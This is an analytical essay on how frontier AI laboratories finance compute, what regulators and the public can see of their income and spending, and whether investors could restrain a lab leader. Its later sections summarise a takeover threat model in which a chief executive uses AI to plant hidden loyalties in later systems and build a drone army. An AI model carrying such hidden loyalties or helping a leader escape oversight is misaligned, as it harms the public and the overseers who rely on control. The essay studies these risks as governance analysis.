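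Meta began borrowing heavily while its cash flow was still positive. In October 2025 it announced a bond sale of up to $30 billion, days after a $27 billion deal with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to finance a data centre in Louisiana (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale*, 2025). Blue Owl owns 80% of that project.

A year later, Meta announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. It began with offerings worth about $35 billion. The other $60 billion would come from an at-the-market programme, which lets a company sell new shares gradually at the market price. Meta has not settled the programme's timing or terms, but plans to start it after launching a new class of non-voting shares, expected in early 2027, so Mark Zuckerberg can raise money from shareholders and keep control, much as Liang did. The chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD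 and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares now on sale, which would be another circular deal.

Meta's commitments of about $825 billion for future spending can explain a plan of that size. The company held $82 billion in cash and securities, so it didn't need to raise money to cover the $2.1 billion it burned. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Like Anthropic, both companies are raising money for planned growth, and they could fund themselves if they were willing to grow more slowly than their rivals.

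### SpaceX and xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, never had a parent as rich as Google's. In October 2025 an investment firm close to its founder, Elon Musk, was raising $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to it, with $12.5 billion of that in debt, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026.

SpaceX's most profitable business is Starlink, which sells satellite internet access. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reported that the division that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That could have paid for about 15% of SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI in that quarter, which was $16.4 billion according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The whole company's adjusted earnings before interest,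 tax and depreciation were $8.8 billion, less than half of its total capital expenditure of $19.6 billion.

The AI division has also begun to make money, with an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.6 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Revenue was more than nine times that of a year earlier, but most of it came from renting chips to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic alone would provide about half of the division's revenue at its contract's starting rate of $1.25 billion a month. Some of SpaceX's AI income may therefore be money that investors gave to a competing laboratory.

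Outside investors had to pay for much of the rest. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share in what was then the largest initial public offering, beating the previous record of $29.4 billion set by the oil company Saudi Aramco. By October it still needed more money, as it expected capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter of the year (Sriram, *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*).

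In the October deal, an entity run by Apollo is to buy Nvidia chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for a little over five years. Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026) describes the terms. The principal payments total $40 billion, plus interest at a rate the two sides have not yet set. Each quarterly payment includes one-twentieth of the financed cost. Once all the equipment has arrived, that will be $2 billion a quarter before interest, nearly all of the satellite division's recent operating profit. Musk announced that the financing had closed, but SpaceX's filing describes a binding commitment to sign, with conditions that could still stop the deal.

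Starlink may help SpaceX more by reassuring lenders than by providing cash. Musk has pointed to its revenue, and to rocket launches, to distinguish SpaceX from companies that only rent out AI chips. Lenders were only partly convinced. In late October, insuring SpaceX's debt against default cost about 2.6% of the debt a year, which is more typical of a company with a poor credit rating, according to NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo*.

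### How much inside income was enough

Up to 2025, High-Flyer's profits and the chips it had already bought were enough for DeepSeek to train models close to the frontier, which probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By 2026, DeepSeek wanted several billion dollars. Starlink's operating profit of almost $10 billion a year would have covered only a small part of SpaceX's AI spending. Meta's operating cash flow, at an annual rate of about $131 billion, covered 94% of its capital expenditure. That cash flow was twice what Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading took in together in 2025.

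A laboratory without a cloud business or a social network could manage on less money than Meta. It is hard to tell from these accounts how much less, because they combine spending on the laboratory with spending on those businesses. The laboratories also had different standards of success. DeepSeek trained good models with far less compute than its American rivals and might have continued to do so, at the risk of falling further behind.

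None of these companies had an AI that could run a business by itself. High-Flyer came closest, because its models choose the trades. But people built those models and decided which funds to offer, including the 2024 switch to funds that only buy shares. Meta's managers credit AI with better targeting of advertisements, and the company's average price per advertisement rose 14% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Meta already had more than three billion daily users to show advertisements to.

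The parent businesses also took a long time to build. High-Flyer had traded for eight years before it founded DeepSeek, and Google had sold advertisements for more than twenty years before its capital expenditure outgrew its cash flow. An AI that could start and run companies might need much less time, but these cases are no basis for estimating how much less.

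## Whether the income or the spending could go unnoticed

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research for about three years without publishing what it earned or spent, and outsiders can still only estimate both. The finances of a laboratory funded by its AI's earnings could be just as hard to determine. The difficulty would depend on what the laboratory was hiding, because income can go unnoticed in three ways.

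Sometimes nobody outside the laboratory knows that the income exists. This is hard to sustain, because somebody has to pay every dollar of it. More often, people know about the income but not its source. In Tegmark's story, anyone could see that the Omegas' film company was making money, but not that an AI was making the films. Or officials may know the amount and the source but be legally required to keep them confidential.

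### Who sees the money

| Observer | What they see | What the public learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The accounts, the contracts behind them and the bank balances | Only what the company publishes, because auditors owe their clients confidentiality |
| Tax authorities | Profits, deductions and payments between related companies | In the United States, nothing about a named company |
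| Banks | Who pays the company and whom it pays | Nothing; banks report suspicious payments to the Treasury and may not tell the customer |
| Exchanges and market regulators | Orders and trades and, through brokers, who placed them | Market totals, and details of one firm if a regulator brings a case |
| Customers | What they bought, from which company and at what price | Whatever they choose to tell, unless a contract forbids it |
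| Staff | Often the source of the income as well as the amount | What comes out through leaks, lawsuits and whistleblowers |

Most of these observers would notice the money arriving, but few could tell that an AI had earned it. A bank can see thousands of buyers paying a software company without knowing whether people or AI agents wrote the program. A tax return shows a company's profit and line of business, but not who or what did the work. Only the company's staff, and auditors who ask the right questions, are likely to know.

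Staff are also the observers a company controls least. OpenAI has never had to publish accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited results for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. The accounts also showed that two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, had supplied about 9% of that revenue. Somebody with access to the accounts presumably passed them on.

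Self-funding would remove some observers, though tax inspectors, banks and staff would remain. American law doesn't generally require private companies to have their accounts audited. Investors and lenders usually insist on audits, so a laboratory with neither would have less reason to pay for one.

### Reporting thresholds for traders and shareholders

If a laboratory traded American shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, would find out very early. The SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) requires anyone whose trades reach the limits in the first row of the table below to identify themselves to the commission. The rule covers any person or company that decides on the trades, and the lawyer Cydney Posner explains that it also counts trades made through companies the trader controls.

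| Filing | Who has to file | What the filing contains | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 13H | Anyone who trades 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | The trader's identity, related companies and brokers | No |
| Form 13F | Managers with at least $100 million in listed American shares, including companies that invest their own money | Holdings at the end of each quarter, within 45 days | Yes |
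| Schedule 13D or 13G | Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The size of the stake and, on 13D, its purpose and the source of the money | Yes |
| Form PF | Advisers with at least $150 million in private funds | The funds' assets, borrowing and risks | No |

Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, a broker's guide for its customers, says that the SEC assigns each large trader an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. The SEC can then ask brokers for that trader's records. A separate regulator for futures collects large traders' positions every day and publishes only totals.

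The first threshold is low, as the trading system imagined earlier shows. With an edge of 0.5% and $200 million of trades a month, it would earn at most $12 million a year, enough to cover Anthropic's compute contracts for about an hour and a half. At its most profitable size, it would trade $22 billion a day, over a thousand times the daily limit. The SEC would therefore know about any trader large enough to matter here, though the public might not.

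A Form 13F lists what a manager held on one day of the quarter. It doesn't show profits or the trades made between reporting dates, so a firm that buys and sells within the day may have almost nothing to list.

Regulators may soon collect less information about private funds. In April 2026 the SEC and the futures regulator proposed raising the threshold for filing Form PF from $150 million to $1 billion, according to EIN Presswire's *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting*. The threshold for the fuller reports that large hedge fund advisers file would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Neither change would affect what regulators know about a laboratory that trades only its own money, because Form PF is for advisers to funds.

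### Listed and private companies

Listed American companies publish three quarterly reports and an annual report each year. According to Mondaq, the quarterly reports are due within 40 days of the quarter's end for larger companies and 45 days for the rest. Companies must also announce important events, such as a major new contract outside their ordinary business, within four business days. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) describes a plan to let companies report every six months instead. If the deadlines stayed the same, investors would first read about January's income in August rather than May.

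A private American company has none of these duties unless it has more than $10 million of assets and, generally, at least 2,000 shareholders. When it sells shares privately, it normally files a short public notice, and it gives accounts to its lenders and larger shareholders. A laboratory that never sold shares or borrowed would not have to file the notice or provide the accounts. Some other countries, including Britain and India, require private companies to file accounts that anyone can read, so a foreign subsidiary may reveal more than its American parent does.

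Anthropic went from a private company to a listed one within months. In June 2026, its only public statement about the coming share sale was two sentences long. Its first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027. capefearadvisors points out that the auditor must then name the matters it found hardest to check, which the prospectus did not have to include. Younger companies with less revenue are exempt, but Anthropic did not register as one. Even if Anthropic never raised money again, it would have to keep reporting for as long as the public held its shares.

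### Anthropic's contracts before the prospectus

Outsiders had begun to work out Anthropic's compute bill before the company published anything. capefearadvisors counted 999 SEC filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of them filed by Anthropic itself. Most came from investment funds that owned a stake, but a few from its suppliers were much more useful for estimating the bill.

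SpaceX's prospectus gave the monthly price and end date of its contract with Anthropic, and the sites that would supply the compute. TeraWulf, which builds data centres, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. Broadcom referred only to "a customer" when it reported its guarantee for the first chip-leasing deal, but it had named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing. The cloud company CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but did not mention Anthropic in any of its SEC filings for the year.

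The largest contracts were the hardest for outsiders to see. Google and Amazon are so big that their deals with Anthropic appeared only in company-wide totals, though the press reported that Amazon's was worth about $100 billion. Adding about $45 billion for SpaceX over three years, the $35 billion chip lease and the CoreWeave deal brings the total to about $187 billion. At the end of June, Anthropic had minimum purchase commitments of $265.6 billion, plus equipment leases. Outsiders could put a figure on at most about three-fifths of these commitments, and they knew the names of most of the main suppliers.

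Even the prospectus did not give a total at first. A confidential draft listed at least $518 billion for six suppliers, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried in September. When the prospectus became public on 26 October, the space for the total was blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch added up the individual deals and reached as much as $807 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that *Fortune* arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion from the same document. Anthropic added the total a week after the prospectus became public.

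| Date in 2026 | Total compute commitments | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| July | about $187 billion | Suppliers' filings, press releases and news reports |
| 29 September | at least $518 billion | Confidential draft seen by Reuters |
| 26 October | $542 billion to $807 billion | Journalists' sums from the first public prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amended prospectus |

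Part of the increase is real, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The SpaceX deal alone grew from about $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion. The total also depends on what the journalists chose to count. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the final total comes from contracts that depend on conditions such as financing and permits, or that can be ended early.

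SpaceX and TeraWulf disclosed their contracts with Anthropic because of their own investors, and would have done so even if Anthropic had paid every bill from sales of Claude. SEC staff also asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the actual contract. If a self-funded laboratory rented from listed companies, its spending would be disclosed in much the same way.

### Jane Street's profits in India

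Income is usually harder to reconstruct than spending, as a case from India shows. Jane Street is privately owned, and the press learns the firm's total revenue mostly from its lenders. Those totals don't show which markets the money comes from.

One source of income became public in April 2024, when Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, over a trading strategy. It emerged in court that the strategy involved options in India and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) then began to look into it.

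According to Moneylife, SEBI found in an interim order of 3 July 2025 that Jane Street's companies made 443.6 billion rupees (about $5.2 billion) on options linked to share indices between January 2023 and March 2025. They lost 76.9 billion rupees on shares and futures, which left a net gain of 366.7 billion rupees, or $4.3 billion according to Fortune (2025).

SEBI alleged that 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million) of the gain, or 13% of the net total, was unlawful. It accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, on 18 days when options expired, according to Kansal (2025), a lawyer writing on an Oxford University law blog. SEBI said the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning to push the index up, while building much larger option positions that would gain when it fell. SEBI barred the firm from the market until it had placed the 48.4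 billion rupees in a blocked account.

Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were ordinary index arbitrage, profiting from differences between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. Its lawyers rely on two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. The New Indian Express' *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* reports that, by the firm's account, neither review found evidence of manipulation in 48 of the 53 periods examined. That is a serious point against SEBI, but the reviews covered trading only up to April 2024, and SEBI's order covers another 11 months.

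There has been no final decision. The firm paid the deposit, and SEBI lifted the trading ban in July 2025. In September an appeals tribunal paused SEBI's hearings because Jane Street wanted to see more of the evidence (The Telegraph India, *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*). In October 2026 SEBI's lawyer said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could explain its trades satisfactorily (Tiwari, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, while SEBI described the case as still under investigation (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*).

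The exchange had records of these trades from the first day, so the income was always known to someone, but the public didn't learn the amounts for two and a half years. Filed accounts would have shown only a small part of them, because most of the group's gains evidently belonged to companies outside India. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Jane Street's Indian unit had trading gains of 47 billion rupees in its 2025 financial year.

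### Following the chips and the electricity

Spending on compute pays for large data centers full of equipment that only a few companies make. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. US accounting rules require a listed supplier to report when one customer accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer.

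Power companies learn about a data centre before it starts running, because they have to connect it to the grid. These connection requests are now large enough to concern national regulators. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK. Local governments publish building permits, and a site with diesel generators or gas turbines usually needs an air quality permit that states their capacity.

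Epoch AI combines these records with satellite images, in a process described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Its researchers look for three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they measure the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling units reveals how much power the site can use:

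IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

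Most sites offer no such check, so Epoch compares several kinds of evidence. Six sources on OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. It expects four out of five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at one gigawatt probably has between 0.7 and 1.4. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin, too much for its size, because its researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

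According to Epoch AI, its database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in late 2025. By 6 November 2026 the share was about 45%, though the true figure could be between 30% and 78%. The compute the database leaves out is not necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and others also track data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a competing model by SemiAnalysis that only paying clients can use.

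Sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss. At the recent rental price of $16 billion per gigawatt a year, a 100-megawatt site would cost $1.6 billion a year. To match Anthropic's $70.7 billion bill for the coming year, a laboratory would need about 44 sites of that size, and chips and power for all of them.

A more serious limit is that a satellite image doesn't show whose models are running inside. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because many contracts between laboratories and cloud companies are secret. A laboratory that rented part of a well-known site could therefore obscure its spending. The cloud company would still know, and as Anthropic's suppliers showed, these companies often have their own investors to inform.

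### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report on compute, but mostly to officials. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that the model will reach that level. It must also keep technical documents stating the compute, time and energy used in training, and give them to officials on request. The Commission publishes a list of models it believes pose systemic risks, but must protect business secrets. The act does not require developers to publish their income or their total spending on compute.

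California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that, together with related companies, had revenue over $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects staff who report serious dangers. It doesn't require developers to disclose how much compute they own or where their money comes from.

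Both compute thresholds are low compared with a frontier budget, so a laboratory near the frontier would be well above them. By the usual estimate, the training run for DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at a reported cost of $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, a run at the European threshold would cost about $17 million and one at the Californian threshold about $170 million. Anthropic spent $170 million on compute in less than two days in the third quarter of 2026.

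The European duties mainly concern models that a developer puts on the market, so they might not cover a model that a laboratory kept to itself and used only for trading. California's law applies once a developer starts training a model above the law's threshold, whether or not the developer plans to sell access. Neither law would show the public how much such a trading model earned.

### How much could stay obscure

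Large AI income could most plausibly go unnoticed at companies that publish quarterly accounts. Alphabet and Meta have to report their results by line of business, but not how much of each result is due to AI. If better models were responsible for 5% of Alphabet's advertising revenue, that would be about $16.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and no line in its accounts would show it. The accounts also don't show how much each company spends on its AI laboratory.

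Private firms publish even less, and the market regulators who see their records look for manipulation and risks to the financial system. A trader that makes a lot of money legally may therefore never hear from them. Two reviews of Jane Street's Indian trades reportedly ended with a recommendation to take no further action (Mint, *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*). Courts may also decline to make regulators publish what they hold. An Indian member of parliament asked the Supreme Court to make SEBI, the market regulator, publish the owners and holdings of certain investment funds. SEBI already receives much of this information, but in October 2026 the court left the matter to the government and SEBI (The Legal 500, *AIF And FPI Disclosures*, 2026).

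These are good reasons to doubt that the public would learn the source of a laboratory's income, or learn it in time, but weaker reasons to think that a laboratory could pay for frontier compute with income nobody had noticed. The next table compares some of the amounts involved with the $70.7 billion that Anthropic's contracts require in the year to September 2027.

| Income | Amount per year | Share of $70.7 billion | What outsiders could miss |
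|---|---|---|---|
| Trading at the SEC's monthly threshold, with an edge of 0.5% | at most $12 million | 0.02% | That the income exists |
| High-Flyer's estimated revenue in 2025 | over $700 million | 1% | The exact amount, and how much went to DeepSeek |
| Jane Street's net gains in India | about $1.9 billion | 3% | The source, until the lawsuit and SEBI's order |
| Medallion, at 66% on $10 billion | $6.6 billion | 9% | How the fund makes its money |
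| 5% of Alphabet's advertising revenue | $16.4 billion | 23% | AI's part in earning it |

The larger the income, the less secret it is. Income that could escape everyone's notice would pay for almost no frontier compute, and people already know that the firms in the other rows are very profitable. Delaying discovery would help a laboratory only a little. For example, Jane Street's net gains in India over 27 months would have paid for about 40 days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

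Alphabet is the exception, because it could fund a frontier laboratory without outsiders knowing how much of the money its AI had earned. They would still see that it was building on a huge scale, since it reports its total capital expenditure every quarter and several of its data centres are in Epoch's database.

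## What a self-funded laboratory would still depend on

Outsiders who can see what a laboratory earns and spends can restrain its leaders only if the laboratory needs something from them. A self-funded laboratory would no longer need investors' money, so investors would lose any power they had to restrain its leaders.

### The argument that investors restrain leaders

If the head of a frontier laboratory tried to use its AI to take control of a country, investors would fear for their money and stop funding the laboratory. It could then no longer pay for the compute its AI runs on, so the attempt would fail, and a leader who foresaw this would not try.

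There seems to be no published version of the whole argument. A reader's comment on the forum post *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* comes closest, though it is about investors' influence in general. The commenter doubts that OpenAI would defy Microsoft, then its main investor, because all other potential investors would see it do so, which would put its future funding at risk.

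*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this restraint by replacing them with systems that obey one person. The report gives investors almost no part in preventing this. Its list of people who should have access to a laboratory's most powerful systems includes the board, staff, auditors, legislators and journalists, but not investors. It does recommend that a company's AI refuse to help executives escape oversight by shareholders.

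Davidson and colleagues treat investors mainly as a source of money. The world spends about $50 trillion a year, half of its economic output, on human labour. If AI could do most of that work, they expect that laboratories would attract massive investment long before the revenue arrived. In one of their scenarios, a company raises trillions of dollars from sales and investors and builds factories and robots. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones only when the government tries to break the company up, after investors have already paid for the factories.

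Investors might also never see a clear moment to withdraw. According to the report, a leader would most plausibly begin by seeking only moderate power. It describes how a chief executive could use AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into later ones without any employee knowing.

These are good replies, but they assume AI far more capable than today's. Investors would also still have a strong motive to resist if they did find out, because a leader who can overthrow a government can also ignore shareholders' rights. The argument therefore depends on what investors could do to resist and whether they could do it in time.

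### Votes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Shareholders can usually vote out a company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but Anthropic's shareholders can't. Its five classes of shares separate voting rights from financial stakes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
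| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four of them can settle any ordinary vote. They will keep 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. In September they also owned about 1.7 billion Class A shares, going by the holdings Financial Express lists. Those shares are roughly a tenth of the company and carry votes on top of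 the 50.1%.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves but can replace the directors who could. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

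An outsider who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the board each year, and the trust would still choose the majority.

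The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, so investors do not. The Foundation owned 26% of that company after a 2025 reorganisation and has veto rights, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. OpenAI has sold many shares since then, which has presumably reduced the Foundation's stake but not its control.

Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and most of DeepSeek's new investors have no votes. Meta's history shows how little shareholders can do against a founder who holds most of the votes. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company pushed back, and it eventually had to pay because of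 lawsuits rather than shareholder votes.

Investors bought these shares knowing that they would have little say. Anthropic warned them that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, and they still asked for several times as many shares as were on offer. A leader can raise money from investors without giving them control, at least while they expect large profits.

### Whose side investors took in 2023

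OpenAI's investors helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, even though they had no vote on the board. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion. But the non-profit's directors controlled that company, and their only duty was to OpenAI's mission.

The directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, a statement quoted by the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen. Altiorem attributes the dismissal to safety concerns, a reason the board did not give publicly.

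Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff then demanded Altman's return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them owned stakes in OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $80 billion, and the crisis could have made those stakes worthless. Microsoft could also have hired the employees and rebuilt OpenAI's products as its own. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

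Investors clearly had power without votes, but they used it to protect a chief executive from the board that was supposed to restrain him. They did so because they expected the company to be worth more with him. If a leader's bid for power seemed likely to raise profits, the same reasoning would lead them to support it.

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter, whose argument Governance Intelligence summarises, compare the crisis to a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Unilever, had let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and the directors tried to stop sales in territories that Israel controls. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave its Israeli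 licensee permanent rights to sell there, so in both cases people appointed to protect a mission lost to people with money.

Neither case involved a leader trying to seize power, so they are only weak evidence of what investors would do if one tried. Microsoft might well have backed the board if Altman had threatened Microsoft's property.

The outcome at OpenAI also depended on its staff. Microsoft's offer to hire them was a serious threat only because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI did most of the staff's work, investors would lose this source of influence, even if the laboratory still needed their money.

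### What a stock market listing adds

A public listing gives investors regular accounts and the power to sue if those accounts mislead them, both of which they lack at a private company. A sudden increase in spending on robots or unexplained data centres would probably show up in a quarterly report, and directors who hid it could face claims for damages.

But investors who relied on the accounts could miss a hidden loyalty in an AI system, because accounts record money and creating such a loyalty may not cost much. Quarterly reports also come out weeks after the quarter ends, and by then a leader might already have done what investors wanted to prevent.

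Lawsuits are slower still, and Anthropic's legal form limits some of them. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Large funds easily meet this threshold, but to win they generally have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. Shareholders would have a better case if the company had lied to them.

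Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

Listing makes investors more likely to find out and gives them some protection against fraud, but it doesn't let them take back the money they paid for their shares.

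### How long the money would last

Unhappy shareholders can sell their Anthropic shares, but that takes no money out of the company. The largest shareholders, those with more than 0.5% of the company, agreed not to sell for up to a year after the listing, though they can sell some shares earlier, according to The Tech Portal.

A falling share price would still force Anthropic to give staff more shares or more cash, and new share sales would bring in less. How soon that mattered would depend on how long it could manage without selling any.

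The next table estimates this for Anthropic. It assumes the company starts with the $250 billion it had after its share sale and receives no more outside money. Its contracts cost $103 billion a year from the first day, as in the earlier example, or $66 billion if it ends the flexible SpaceXAI contract. Other costs are 30% of revenue but never less than $10 billion a year, and the cash earns no interest.

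| Yearly revenue | Cash lasts, with all contracts | Cash lasts, without SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|
| $67.8 billion, the third-quarter pace | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Half of that | 3.2 years | 5.9 years |
| Nothing | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |

The contracts cost less in the first year and more afterwards, but using the real schedule changes the middle column by at most about three months. The larger uncertainty is revenue, which was still growing quickly in October. With no new investment and no revenue growth, Anthropic could pay its bills for more than four years, or for about two years if every customer left.

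That is a long time compared with the scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which AI produces years of new technology in months. Threatening to withhold new money would work only against a plan that took several years or needed much more compute than Anthropic has already ordered.

Amodei made a similar point on the day of the listing. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, adding that the sale had put the company in a stronger financial position (Hindustan Times). He meant that Anthropic could take the time it needed to make its systems safe. Money already in the bank does give a leader the freedom to resist pressure, whether that leader is careful or reckless.

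Investors can still withhold money they have only promised. Anthropic's undrawn convertible notes and bank credit total $92 billion, more than a third of the cash in the estimate. That appears to include $20 billion that Google has tied to performance targets and $15 billion that Amazon has made conditional. The lenders behind Anthropic's first large chip lease also release money in stages as equipment arrives, so they could presumably stop if Anthropic broke the terms.

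OpenAI relies on new investment to cover its losses, so its investors could force large cuts much sooner than Anthropic's could. The argument that investors restrain leaders is therefore strongest for a laboratory that loses money and has little saved, and weakest for one that funds itself.

### Customers, suppliers, lenders and governments

A laboratory that needed no investors would still need paying customers. Most of Anthropic's customers can stop paying at any time, so they can act faster than shareholders. But millions of them would have to stop together to put pressure on the company, and most would want a good alternative first.

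A few large companies could do more damage. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounts, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. If all three stopped selling Claude and none of those customers bought it directly, Anthropic would be close to the middle row of the table. Many probably would buy directly, so the loss would be smaller.

The same three companies supply much of its compute. A supplier that cut off a laboratory would affect it sooner than an investor who refused to buy shares, because the models running on the supplier's machines would stop at once. A cloud company can act within days, as Amazon did in January 2021 when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month.

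How freely suppliers could do this to Anthropic depends on their contracts. SpaceXAI can end its contract at short notice from early 2027. Anthropic's other large contracts bind it for years and presumably bind the suppliers too, unless Anthropic stops paying or breaks the terms. Attempting a coup would surely break the terms, but a supplier would need evidence of the attempt before giving up more than $100 billion in future payments.

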